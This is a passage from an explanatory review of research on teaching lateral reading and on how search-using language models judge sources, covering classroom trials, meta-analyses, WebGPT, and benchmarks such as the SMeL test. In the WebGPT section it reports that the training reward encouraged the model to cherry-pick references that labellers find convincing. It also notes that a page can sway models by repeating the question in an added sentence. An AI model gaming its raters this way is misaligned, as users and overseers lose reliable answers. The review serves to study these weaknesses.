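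The curriculum came from a national project based on Caulfield's four moves, and Caulfield was one of the researchers. Students spent three class sessions learning the moves and three more practising them on material about immigration. They also had three homework assignments.

Students took the tests in the third and tenth weeks of the semester. Each test had four problems: a photograph, a claim by an advocacy group or industry body, a health article and a news story. Some items were accurate, including a strange report that a school district had armed its students with rocks. Students rated how much they trusted each item and explained why. For each answer, they earned 1 point for reacting to the content, 2 for showing an intention to investigate, 3 for searching but reaching a wrong or irrelevant conclusion, and 4 for searching and judging the item correctly.

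Before the course, almost nobody in either group earned a 4. Afterwards, the untrained students earned a 4 on at most 1% of each type of problem, so repeated testing is very unlikely to explain the results in the nutrition course. The trained students earned a 4 on 44% of the news stories, 29% of the photographs, 24% of the health articles and 14% of the advocacy claims. They averaged a 4 on about one problem in four, and 61% of them earned at least one.

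After adjusting for homework and other factors, Brodsky and colleagues estimate that training multiplied the odds of scoring a 4 by 36, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 185. This is less dramatic than it sounds because the starting odds were tiny. If an untrained student has a 1% chance of scoring a 4, multiplying the odds by 36 raises that chance to 27%.

Students who attempted more homework did better, and so did those in an online version of the course, which *Associations Between Online Instruction in Lateral Reading Strategies and Fact-Checking COVID-19 News* (2021) describes. Practice may well help, but conscientious students also do more homework and write fuller answers. Fuller answers could raise their scores, because a student who searched but didn't mention it could not earn a 4.

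### Lessons in biology, geography and other subjects

Both college courses had room for a few extra lessons. School timetables are fuller, and an early trial by McGrew (2020), in *Learning to evaluate*, took eight lessons. McGrew and Breakstone (2023), in *Civic Online Reasoning Across the Curriculum*, argue that this teaching should be shared across subjects, and they developed and tested materials for doing so. Sharing it is attractive because every subject has its own unreliable websites, and because students may judge a source better when they are already learning about its topic.

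*Measuring what matters*, an article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, describes how biology and geography teachers worked with researchers to teach lateral reading to ninth-graders, who are about 14 or 15, during the 2021–22 school year. In a unit on caffeine, for example, students watched someone investigate an article about caffeine's benefits from a website funded by beverage industry groups. They then investigated another caffeine article themselves.

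The article analyses answers from 109 students of one biology teacher, who taught five hour-long lessons. On a climate website task like the one in the nutrition course, 8 students tried to read laterally before the lessons and 67 afterwards. The study had no control group. The teacher had also helped design the lessons, so a teacher who had not might not get the same result.

A Canadian programme called CTRL-F reached far more students. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2,278 middle and high school students and compared 316 of them with 287 untrained students of the same teachers. The trained students used lateral reading more than the untrained ones. CIVIX, the charity that runs the programme, reports on its page *The Evidence* that students' use of lateral reading rose from 11%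 before the programme to 59% after it.

The table shows how many students succeeded in each trial and how many still did not. The trials used different tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Trial | What counts as success | Before | After | Without success after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakstone and colleagues, 87 students | Left the site to check it | 3% | 77% | 23% |
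| Same students | Left the site and correctly questioned it | 2% | 41% | 59% |
| Brodsky and colleagues, 136 trained students | Searched and judged correctly at least once in four problems | 6% | 61% | 39% |
| *Measuring what matters*, 109 students | Tried to read laterally | 7% | 61% | 39% |
| CIVIX, about 2,300 students | Read laterally | 11% | 59% | 41% |

### Searching and still getting it wrong

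Many students search and still reach the wrong conclusion. Some of the ninth-graders learned that Exxon Mobil had funded the climate website and took this as a sign of credibility, presumably because a large company had thought the site worth supporting. Others were impressed that engineers worked for the organisation. Some opened Wikipedia but missed the important part of the article.

These students had followed the lesson's first instruction. *Preparing to Support Students' Lateral Reading*, a set of slides for teachers, lists what else they need to do: choose good search terms, recognise a credible outside source, find the relevant passage in it, and understand what that passage implies about the original site. The last step can require knowledge of the subject. A student who doesn't know that limits on fossil fuels would cost an oil company money won't see why Exxon's name on a list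 of donors matters.

This complicates a hopeful conclusion from the expert study, where most of the Stanford undergraduates seemed to lack only the impulse to leave the page. School and college lessons can give students that impulse in a few hours, but many then run into difficulties that a short course has less time to fix.

Class discussion after the search may help. *Conversations After Lateral Reading* examines whether whole-class discussions during four lessons in six high school social studies classes were about the particular example or about reusable knowledge and skills. After the malaria exercise, for instance, a class could discuss whether mosquito nets work, or why a charity evaluator's rating is better evidence than the look of a website. The second discussion is more useful when students meet their next unfamiliar site, and the advice to teachers in the article's subtitle is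 to "focus on process, not content". But some content is needed too, as the Exxon mistake shows.

*Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026), in the *American Educational Research Journal*, also looks at how students reason about digital sources and digital claims during lessons, whereas a test can record only what they finally write. Judging a source is easily confused with judging a claim. Learning that an oil company funds a website lowers the site's credibility but doesn't show that any particular sentence on it is false, and the site may still quote a correct temperature record. To judge a claim, a student needs to check whether other sources support it, which is called corroboration. This applies to credible sources too, since a respected newspaper can get a number wrong.

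How researchers score these tasks also conflicts somewhat with how McGrew describes the skill. In a 2024 interview with the University of Maryland's College of Education, McGrew said that credibility depends on context and that students in the same class "might come to different conclusions" depending on how they weigh different factors. But a test needs a correct answer, so the tasks mostly use clear cases, such as a climate website with hidden oil funding. The results are therefore less informative about harder cases, where a source has both real expertise and something to sell.

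### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Many studies of misinformation only ask people to rate how credible or accurate something is, and these ratings can miss improvements in reasoning. Before the modules, one student in the nutrition course was wary of the oil-funded climate website because it had "way too many colors and boxes on the home page" and asked for donations. After the modules, the same student looked up a similar site, found on Wikipedia that Exxon had funded it, and distrusted it for that reason. The student's rating might hardly have changed, although the reasoning had become much better.

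If a test contains only misleading items, a lesson can also raise students' scores without improving their reasoning, by making them suspicious of everything. Figures from the Canadian programme suggest that correct answers with poor reasons are common. According to *New Canadian CTRL-F program significantly boosts students' ability to spot misinformation*, only 9% of students' correct answers mentioned meaningful context before the course, compared with 50% afterwards. Someone who counted only correct answers would have missed most of this improvement, and also that half of the correct answers still lacked a good reason.

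*Measuring what matters* adds that many tests use screenshots or invented posts, which leave students with nothing to investigate. In one such test, participants were supposed to distrust a made-up tweet that cited a UN report on the rise of left-wing extremism. But the respected magazine *Foreign Policy* once ran a similar headline about far-right extremism. A student who learned to look up the source would trust the real headline, while one who learned to distrust alarming language would wrongly reject it.

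The solution in most of the classroom trials was to use live websites and have students explain their answers. But people then have to read and score every answer, and web pages can disappear. A YouTube video in the civics study disappeared after the first test, and its replacement was unavailable to some students.

*Measuring what matters* therefore also tries out a multiple-choice question whose wrong answers are common mistakes from students' written answers. The question is whether a Wikipedia entry on gun control with more than 200 linked citations is a better place to start research than a personal page on Duke University's website. The share of students who chose the right reasoning rose from 6% to 59%. A third still chose an answer that treated university web pages as always reliable.

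This question is quick to mark and detects a real change in what students believe. But students can also get it right by remembering that their teacher approves of Wikipedia, and they might then replace their old rule about web addresses with another rule about surface features. Testing whether students know how to search requires a task in which they have to search.

Asking students about their own habits works even less well. In the civics study, students said before the course that they used lateral reading strategies between "sometimes" and "often", though only 7% of them did so successfully on any problem. Their answers also didn't show who would benefit from the lessons, since the trained students who later succeeded at least once had reported about the same habits as those who never succeeded. General knowledge about the media didn't distinguish these two groups either. Students had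 answered 74% of the questions about it correctly before the course, so most already knew that the media can be biased, but they lacked a way to check.

### How long it lasts

The Canadian results are encouraging. The 994 students who took a second test, on average six weeks after the programme ended, showed no decline. They were fewer than half of all the students, and the classes that took the second test may have been the keener ones, but a large drop would probably still have been visible.

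Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, tested students after a longer delay and found much smaller effects. At a Swedish school, some classes spent about half an hour on a fact-checking workshop called the News Evaluator and then discussed it with their teacher. Three months later, these students were not significantly better than a control group at judging credible and misleading news, apart from a marginal improvement on one difficult item. They also did not report using digital verification tools more often.

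The two results are compatible, since half an hour is far less teaching than the Canadian students received. The Swedish study also had no test straight after the workshop, so it can't show whether the students learned something and forgot it or never learned much. The researchers had hoped for 1,000 students but could match the earlier and later answers of only 459, which makes it easier to miss a small effect. Lessons in ordinary subjects at the same school, some of which included lateral reading exercises, had no significant long-term effect. Nygren and Efimova quote Wineburg and colleagues' remark that short classroom interventions cannot "do magic", and they recommend repeated practice spread over time.

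### How much depends on the teacher

In the civics study, one instructor's students had about four times the odds of a full score as another's, after adjusting for other factors. Brodsky and colleagues take this as a reason to train instructors carefully, but the difference may be partly due to the study's design. All of an instructor's students took the two versions of the test in the same order, so the researchers could not separate the instructor's effect from the difficulty of the second test. In the Canadian programme, differences in how teachers delivered the course did not change its effect.

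A trial at Georgia State University avoided the question by removing most of the teacher's role. The political scientist Mike Evans worked with Wineburg's group to add six online modules to an American government course with 15 instructors, who only had to list the modules on the schedule. Wineburg reports in The Conversation that 3,488 students spent 150 minutes on the modules over a semester, and that their scores rose by 18%. He mentions no control group. The gain is smaller than the one in Lincoln, but the students also received less teaching, and a university can easily offer the same modules to thousands of students each year.

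Students' political loyalties may also matter. *Influence of Political Orientation on Civic Online Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 conference paper on 364 college students in a civics course, reports that liberal and unaffiliated students used Wikipedia more after the lessons, but conservative students did not. If some students distrust the outside sources that a course recommends, telling them to leave the page will help them less. This is a milder form of Levy's worry that people come to trust new sources only through institutions they already believe.

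### Browsing without a prompt

In all of these trials, students knew they were being tested on how they judged information. The civics test labelled one of its problems "fake news". Such prompts do little by themselves. Of the 87 nutrition students, 84 ignored the invitation to open a new tab the first time they saw it. After a course on lateral reading, though, the same invitation could remind students what they were supposed to do.

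Outside the classroom, students get no such reminder and earn no marks for checking. Brodsky and colleagues suggest that even in the test, students may have searched only when a problem interested them or when they cared about getting it right. They call for research on whether students use the strategies outside the classroom. The closest evidence from these trials is that the Swedish students reported not using verification tools more often, but self-reports are unreliable.

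There are a few anecdotes, such as one teacher's report to CIVIX that students had started bringing in claims from TikTok and YouTube that they wanted to check or had already debunked. The teacher also said some were proud of debunking things their parents had seen on Facebook. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to record what students do on their own devices, weeks after the lessons, without being asked to check anything.

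## Pooled results and trials with adults, 2022 to 2026

The classroom trials used different lessons, tests and scoring rules, so averaging their percentages makes little sense. A meta-analysis instead converts every result into an effect size and averages those, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Fendt and colleagues did this for 246 effects from 64 experiments with 17,120 participants in total. Most of the experiments took place in schools and universities, and the median course lasted 90 minutes.

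The average effect was *g* = 0.42. If test scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people. The experiments covered four ways of teaching people to judge sources:

| Approach | What people learn to do | Experiments | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral reading | Leave the page and look up its source | 14 | 0.55 |
| Historical thinking | Read a document as a historian would, considering its author, its context and other documents | 7 | 0.42 |
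| Sourcing | Ask who made a document, when and for what purpose | 23 | 0.41 |
| Multiple document literacy | Compare and combine several texts | 20 | 0.35 |

Lateral reading has the largest average effect, but its lead is uncertain. Its advantage over the other three approaches combined was 0.18, with a *p*-value of .093. If all the approaches worked equally well, a difference at least this large would appear about 9% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%, but Fendt and colleagues used a 10% threshold to miss fewer real differences, and therefore conclude that lateral reading is more effective.

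They also acknowledge that the approach might be confounded with other, unreported features of the courses. Still, a real advantage is plausible, because lateral reading suits the web and involves less reading than comparing several long texts. Longer lateral reading courses also had larger effects, by about 0.10 for every extra 100 minutes, which fits the contrast between the Canadian programme and the half-hour Swedish workshop.

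### What the next school can expect

The average effect of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.75, which shows how precisely the meta-analysis estimates that average. The 95% prediction interval, from −0.34 to 1.44, shows where the effect in one new trial is likely to fall. The prediction interval is more useful to a head teacher considering lateral reading, because the school's own result may differ from the average.

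If effects follow a bell curve, this interval implies about a one in ten chance that the effect at the next school will be below zero, meaning that trained students will do worse on the test than the comparison group. There is about a one in five chance that the effect will be below 0.2, which few people would notice, and more than a one in four chance that it will be above 0.8, which is very large for a short course.

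Fendt and colleagues looked for features that successful courses had in common. Courses that used the open internet had an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.38 for those that used no digital technology. Courses that mixed online and in-person teaching averaged 0.78. But real differences between results, rather than chance, accounted for 87% of the variation, and adjusting for all the significant features only reduced this to 85%. Most of what makes a course succeed or fail is therefore still unknown, so a school that adopts lateral reading should test its students against a comparison class.

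The result also depends on what the test measures. Across all four approaches, the average effect was 0.51 on how people search but only 0.29 on how well they judge credibility. Fendt and colleagues call the effects on different outcomes "comparable" in their discussion, although their analysis found this difference statistically significant. The difference matches the results of the nutrition course, where most students learned to leave the website but fewer than half correctly questioned it.

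Some of the scoring makes this worse. Fendt and colleagues complain that certain studies gave a single score for both using the strategy and reaching the right conclusion, so a student who reached the right conclusion another way could get the lowest mark. This gives trained students an advantage. For anyone who mainly wants people to trust the right sources, 0.29 is the more relevant figure.

### Are the disappointing results missing?

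If researchers tend not to report disappointing results, the average in a meta-analysis will be too high. Fendt and colleagues ran several checks for this publication bias and concluded that it was unlikely.

Most of the checks look at small studies, which give noisy results. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, the remaining ones will show larger effects than the big studies. Fendt and colleagues found no clear sign of this in a plot of the results or in a formal test. Another method detected some bias and lowered the estimate of the overall effect from 0.42 to 0.36.

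But their z-curve analysis is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. This method uses the strength of the significant results to estimate the share of all tests researchers ran, including unreported ones, that were significant. The estimate was 16% (confidence interval 6% to 32%), but 51% (45% to 57%) of the results Fendt and colleagues could see were significant. If no results were missing, the two shares should be about the same.

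Suppose researchers ran 100 tests and 16 were significant. For those 16 to make up 51% of the reported results, the researchers must have left out about 69 of the 84 non-significant results. Even at the upper limit of 32%, more than half of the non-significant results would be missing.

The estimate of 16% is imprecise, because the 246 effects come from only 64 experiments and many of them are related. The missing results may not all be whole experiments, since a researcher who measured five outcomes may have reported only the three that worked. The same analysis predicts that 69% of the significant results would be significant again if somebody repeated the studies exactly, so most of them are probably not flukes. This kind of teaching most likely does work on average, but by less than 0.42, and the figure of 0.55 for lateral reading is probably also too high.

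### Trials with adults

Most adults will never take a six-hour course in judging websites, so researchers have tested much shorter interventions with them. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (*Psychological Science*, July 2026) reports a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. One group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, another learned to search online for evidence about specific claims, and a control group received neither intervention.

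Both interventions slightly improved discernment, though some of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in both groups also seemed to search for more information. Two weeks later, discernment had improved in every group, including the control group, and there was no longer a detectable difference between the trained groups and the control group, so there is no good evidence that the benefit lasted two weeks. The control group may have learned from taking the test, or the trained groups may have lost part of their advantage.

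The two interventions seem to have improved discernment in different ways. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones.

*Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* reports an online experiment with 1,336 people that comes closer to testing lateral against vertical reading. Some participants learned to look for warning signs in the content itself, such as unusual formatting. Others learned to consult outside sources, such as by reading laterally or searching for where else an image had appeared. Other groups received a general warning about misinformation or advice on correcting other people's posts.

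People who learned to inspect the content became more sceptical of both false and true news. People who learned to consult outside sources believed false news less and trusted true news more. This fits the likelihood ratios in the first section, because many accurate articles have odd formatting, while an outside source can give a reason to trust an article or to doubt it.

### Knowing how to check and bothering to do it

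*Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 5,387 British adults. Each participant saw one imitation Facebook post about climate change, Covid-19 or nutrition and rated how scientifically valid it was. Participants could leave the page and search for as long as they liked. Some first saw a pop-up that recommended lateral reading and click restraint, and they typically spent 11 seconds on it. Others could double their fee of 70p by answering correctly.

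In the first experiment, about 78% of people were right without any help, and neither the pop-up nor the money noticeably changed that. But several of the posts came from outlets that participants already knew. Two posts covered the same scientific article in similar words, and 91% of participants judged the BBC News post correctly, compared with 77% for the *Daily Mail* post. Among people who saw the pop-up, only 7% used both techniques when they trusted the source, while 20% did when they didn't know the source.

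For the second experiment, Panizza and colleagues therefore chose outlets that few participants would recognise. Without help, 65% of people judged the post correctly, compared with 66% with the pop-up, 71% with the money and 73% with both. The pop-up increased use of the techniques more than the money did, but the money improved accuracy more. On a finer score that gave more credit for confident correct answers, the pop-up showed a small benefit, but the evidence for it became borderline once the analysis allowed for the small number of posts.

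Time is part of the explanation. Participants who saw only the pop-up spent a median of 34 seconds on the post, one second longer than those without help. Those who were paid but saw no pop-up spent 48 seconds, and those with both spent 58. The pop-up told people how to check but gave them no new reason to do so. This matters because the classroom trials left open whether people will check sources when nobody asks them to.

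People who reported using both techniques were also more accurate, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In the second experiment, between 13% and 22% of those who claimed to have used the techniques had never left the study's page. The experiments were also designed for computers, while most people use social media on phones, where opening a second page is more awkward.

Money may also help less when politics is involved. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* asked 350 American crowd workers to judge 20 politically charged research findings, half of which the researchers had reversed. Half of the workers could earn ten cents for each correct answer, but partisan beliefs were resistant to the incentive. People who are sure of an answer have little reason to search for it, even for a bonus.

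### When searching makes people believe false news

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found that outside information can do harm, whereas the other results so far suggest that it helps a little or at least does no harm. Their *Nature* paper, *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, reports five experiments between 2019 and 2021 in which Americans judged popular news articles, mostly within two or three days of publication. Most of these articles had no published fact-checks yet, so the researchers paid professional fact-checkers to rate them.

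In the first experiment, some participants judged the articles straight away, while others first received instructions to search online for evidence. Searching raised the share of false or misleading articles that people rated as true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30%. In the second experiment, people rated an article, searched, and then rated it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had called it true changed to false.

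The third experiment used the same articles three to six months later, since fact-checks often take days or weeks to appear. The effect was almost as large. The fourth used articles about Covid-19, which reliable outlets were covering heavily, and gave a similar result.

Searching also increased belief in true articles. The table's last column subtracts the change for false articles from the change for true ones, so a positive number means discernment improved.

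| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. As 2, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. As 2, Covid-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, recorded searches | +10.7 | +15 | +4.3 |

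Some of these differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern suggests that searching mainly made people more willing to believe whatever they had read. It is less clear that searching made them worse at telling true from false. In the experiments where people rated an article twice, belief in true news also had less room to rise, because most people had already rated true articles from mainstream outlets correctly.

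Aslett and colleagues propose that searching can raise belief in false articles because people find unreliable pages. In their fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded participants' Google results, and the researchers rated the sites with scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news outlets. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% for a true article. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison wasn't randomised, so people who got better results may also have been better at judging news.

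The wording of the query made a large difference. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of this gap arises because searching for a headline leads back to the article, but the figures were still 57% and 18% when the original article was excluded.

One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Reliable outlets rarely use that phrase. Of the queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those with "famine" but not "engineered" did. Researchers call this a data void, meaning a search whose results fill with unreliable pages because little reliable information exists. Low-quality outlets also reuse one another's stories, so a reader who finds the claim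 on three such sites may be seeing the same report each time.

Five experiments support the finding, but the fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Searching did less harm for the articles they most agreed were false. When the researchers left out the articles on which the fact-checkers were most closely divided, the main result was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they rechecked. In the fifth experiment, 62% of the search group dropped out, compared with 20% of the control group.

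A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found a result in the opposite direction. After 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Their searches may have turned up better information. The difference suggests that the effect of searching depends on what information is available, so these results don't show that looking things up is generally harmful.

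### Checking a claim and checking its source

It is unclear whether this counts against lateral reading. The participants in the *Nature* study left the page and looked for other sources, but they were told to find evidence about the article's central claim, not to find out who had published it.

Searching for words from the article to check the famine claim returns other pages that use the same words, while searching for the outlet's name returns pages about the outlet. The article may be an hour old, but the outlet has often existed for years, so others have had time to write about its errors and its owners. The outlet's wording of one headline also has little influence on the results of a search for its name. In the University of Central Florida article *Doing Your Own Online Fact-checking May Not Be as Effective*, Kevin Aslett, who led the study, recommends lateral reading and advises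 people to check the source instead of the individual claim. He points out that fact-checking organisations lack the resources to investigate every claim, so a search for a claim often finds nothing that contradicts it.

Defenders of lateral reading can add that the participants had no training. The instructions asked for high-quality evidence, but also told people who found nothing from a trusted source to look for evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". A course in lateral reading would teach click restraint and better queries, which address the problems the browser extension recorded.

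These replies are reasonable, but they don't settle the matter. Aslett and colleagues repeated the experiment without some of the instructions and found similar effects. They also found that people in the control group who searched without being encouraged to were more likely to believe false articles. This is weaker evidence, because people who choose to search may differ from others. If a student remembers only "look it up" from a teacher's advice, the student may do what these people did. The study didn't test source checks, so it can't show that they would have worked better.

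Lateral reading includes searches about claims, such as Caulfield's "find better coverage", as well as source checks. Source checks can also fail, as they did for the historian whose search for minimumwage.com returned only pages from the organisation behind it. The pooled results don't help much in assessing claim searches, because Fendt and colleagues left out experiments that taught only claim-checking.

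Checking only the source can also lead readers to dismiss true stories, because unreliable outlets publish some. In the *Nature* experiments, searching for the claim raised belief in true articles from low-quality outlets by 8 to 23 percentage points.

The German trial compares the two methods most directly because it taught each to a separate group from the same population. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports no backfire from either method, so searching for a claim may be safe when people have learned how to do it. Since the two methods affected trust in different ways, it would make sense to use them together. A reader could look up an unfamiliar outlet first and then, if the story matters, search for the claim in neutral words, such as "famine" and "United States", instead of pasting in the headline.

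## Search-using language models and their judgement of sources, 2021 to early 2026

People who search for a false claim often find more pages that repeat it. A search agent can have the same problem, and whether it learns to avoid it depends partly on what its developers reward. An early and well-documented search agent is WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to use a web browser. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model worked and what the people who scored its answers had to check.

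### How WebGPT browsed and learned

At each step, WebGPT received a text summary that included the question, its past actions and part of the current page, and it replied with a single command. It could search Bing, follow a link, find words on the page, scroll, go back or quote a passage. When it quoted a passage, the software saved the text with the page's title and domain name. After at most 100 actions, the model wrote its answer using only the question and the saved quotes.

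These commands were enough for lateral reading, since the model could always search Bing for a site's name. Whether it learned to do so depended on its training. In the first stage, contractors used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the model learned to copy their commands.

Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers and chose the better one in each pair. From about 16,000 of these choices, a second model, called a reward model, learned to give any answer and its quotes a score *r*. The scores predict what people will choose:

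*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))*

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time.

OpenAI used these scores for reinforcement learning, and also tried a simpler method in which the model answered each question 64 times and only the highest-scoring answer was kept. The simpler method worked better. People preferred its answers 68% of the time over those of the model trained only by imitation, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. They also preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

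### What the labellers had to check

The contractors who compared answers, known as labellers, followed a set procedure. They read an answer and its quotes, rated the trustworthiness of the references it relied on, and marked how well each claim was supported. They then did the same for the second answer and gave an overall verdict. A claim counted as supported if it was common knowledge or a reliable reference backed it up. The most important criterion for the overall verdict was whether an answer contained unsupported information, followed by whether it answered the question.

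Labellers did not have to do their own research. Nakano and colleagues thought this would be "difficult and subjective", whereas judging whether a quote supports a claim is fairly easy. The concern is reasonable, because a reward model learns little from labellers who disagree, and two labellers agreed only 73% of the time even with this procedure. But the procedure meant that labellers could read vertically, judging an unfamiliar site by its title, its domain name and a flattering passage from it.

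The trustworthiness ratings also had little direct influence. For most of the project, labellers could skip them in 90% of comparisons, and only the overall verdict was used in training. A labeller's doubts about a source therefore affected training only if they changed the verdict.

OpenAI told one group of new contractors to use a search engine to fact-check any claims that weren't obvious. It had hired them to compare WebGPT's answers, stripped of citations, to the most popular answers on Reddit. They preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time, but OpenAI used their verdicts only to evaluate the model, not to train it.

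### Which habits the reward encouraged

Suppose WebGPT finds a useful page on an unfamiliar site, runs three searches to find out who runs the site, and learns nothing bad. It then quotes the page and writes the same answer it would have written without the searches, so it gets the same score. If the searches reveal a problem and the model drops the page, its score rises only if labellers would have noticed the problem themselves. The reward therefore gives a model little reason to investigate a site unless labellers already distrust it.

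Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that WebGPT's training procedure encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. In a test on conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, questions that took the false belief for granted seemed to get more inaccurate answers than neutral ones, though the sample was too small to be sure. One remedy they suggest is debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim.

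The reward also didn't teach the model to count sources properly. Nakano and colleagues print WebGPT's answer to a randomly chosen question about why some words are considered bad. The answer lists five references, but three are passages from the same Vermont Public Radio page, and every citation in its text leads to that page. A labeller who checks only whether each claim has support would find no fault with the answer, although it relies on a single source.

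The training still helped on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best version of WebGPT gave true answers to 75% of them, more than GPT-3 did without a browser. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their own instructions to prefer reliable sources. But WebGPT almost always tried to answer, while GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged caution, declined to comment on 49% of the questions. WebGPT also sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages. When asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

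### What sways a model when pages disagree

WebGPT's labellers judged its sources, at least in principle. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied how models judge conflicting evidence on their own. They had GPT-4 write controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find real pages on both sides. They then took the passage most relevant to the question from each page.

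Wan and colleagues then gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and had it choose an answer. They repeated this with many opposing passages, in both orders, and calculated each passage's win rate, which is how often the model's answer agreed with it. The models included GPT-4, LLaMA-2 Chat and an early version of Claude.

Next, they edited the passages to see what would change the win rate. Adding things that tend to impress people, such as scientific references or a more confident tone, made little difference or even lowered the win rate, compared with a meaningless edit that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Edits that made a passage seem more relevant worked much better. It was enough to add an opening sentence that repeated the question word for word and stated that the text was about it.

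Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people find important, such as references and a neutral tone. Ignoring these features is less worrying than it sounds, because they are easy to fake, and a reference list helped to mislead several historians in the Stanford study.

The reliance on relevance is a weakness, though. The extra sentence contains no evidence, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and any website owner can add such a sentence. For example, the seller of the £100 ticket could put "Which is the cheapest refundable flight to Lisbon?" at the top of the page.

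This experiment tested only vertical reading. Wan and colleagues removed the web addresses and publication dates, and told the models to use only the text in front of them. A person under these conditions could not have found out who wrote the passages either. The results show what models do when they have no information about a source, but not whether they would make good use of its name.

### Fan fiction against an encyclopedia

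*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents labelled with their supposed web addresses. The test, whose full name is the Synthetic Media Literacy Test, uses invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so that models cannot already know the answers. GPT-4o wrote documents about each one in the style of different sources. *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia served as reliable sources. The others were Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling conspiratorial texts with no particular author.

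In one example, an encyclopedia article puts the annual budget of an invented disability institute at $11 billion, while a character in a piece of fan fiction remembers reading that it is $9.5 billion. Anyone who notices the source labels should use the encyclopedia's figure.

The test has three tasks, and in each of them the models also receive irrelevant web pages as filler:

- Ignoring dubious sources. The only document that answers the question is an untrustworthy one, and the model should reply "I don't know".
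- Resolving contradictions. A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different numbers, and the model should give the reliable one.
- Active filtering. The model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, each of which contains a fact that the other lacks. It fails if the unreliable document's fact gets into the summary.

The table shows how often some of the models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction, which is the clearest case because the text is openly a story. The last two columns are averages over the three reliable sources. Claude 3.7 ran without its reasoning mode.

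| Model | Reasoning | Answered from the story alone | Failed to give the reliable number | Put the story's fact in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 92% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 100% | 25% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | No | 100% | 26% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 | No | 100% | 22% | 80% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 98% | 5% | 35% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 97% | 4% | 38% |
| o3 | Yes | 100% | 5% | 52% |
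| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 71% | 11% | 14% |

Reasoning models were far better at resolving contradictions. Ahdritz and Kleiman's claim that these models did better across all three tasks is only partly true. On the first task, Gemini was the only reasoning model with a clear advantage. On the third, o3 included the story's fact in its summary more often than GPT-4o did. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones from the same family.

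Models accepted facts from Reddit more often than from any other unreliable source. The models in the table included those facts in their summaries between 57% and 91% of the time. This is harder to call a failure, since a moderated forum is often right, and Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy.

The first task is also less damning than it looks. Ahdritz and Kleiman write that they explicitly told the models to ignore unreliable sources, but the prompt in their appendix is milder, telling models to "evaluate the quality of sources and discard those that are less trustworthy". Only one document was relevant, so it isn't obvious what it was less trustworthy than. The prompt also allowed only an answer or "I don't know". A careful person might have replied that the only figure available comes from a 4chan post and shouldn't be relied on, which would have been more useful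 than either permitted response.

These objections don't apply to the third task, where the models could write what they liked and had a good source to work from. It is also the task most like what a search agent does when it writes a report.

### Knowing which source is better and using the worse one

Ahdritz and Kleiman report that every model they tested could correctly identify the better sources when asked separately, but the models failed to act on these judgements.

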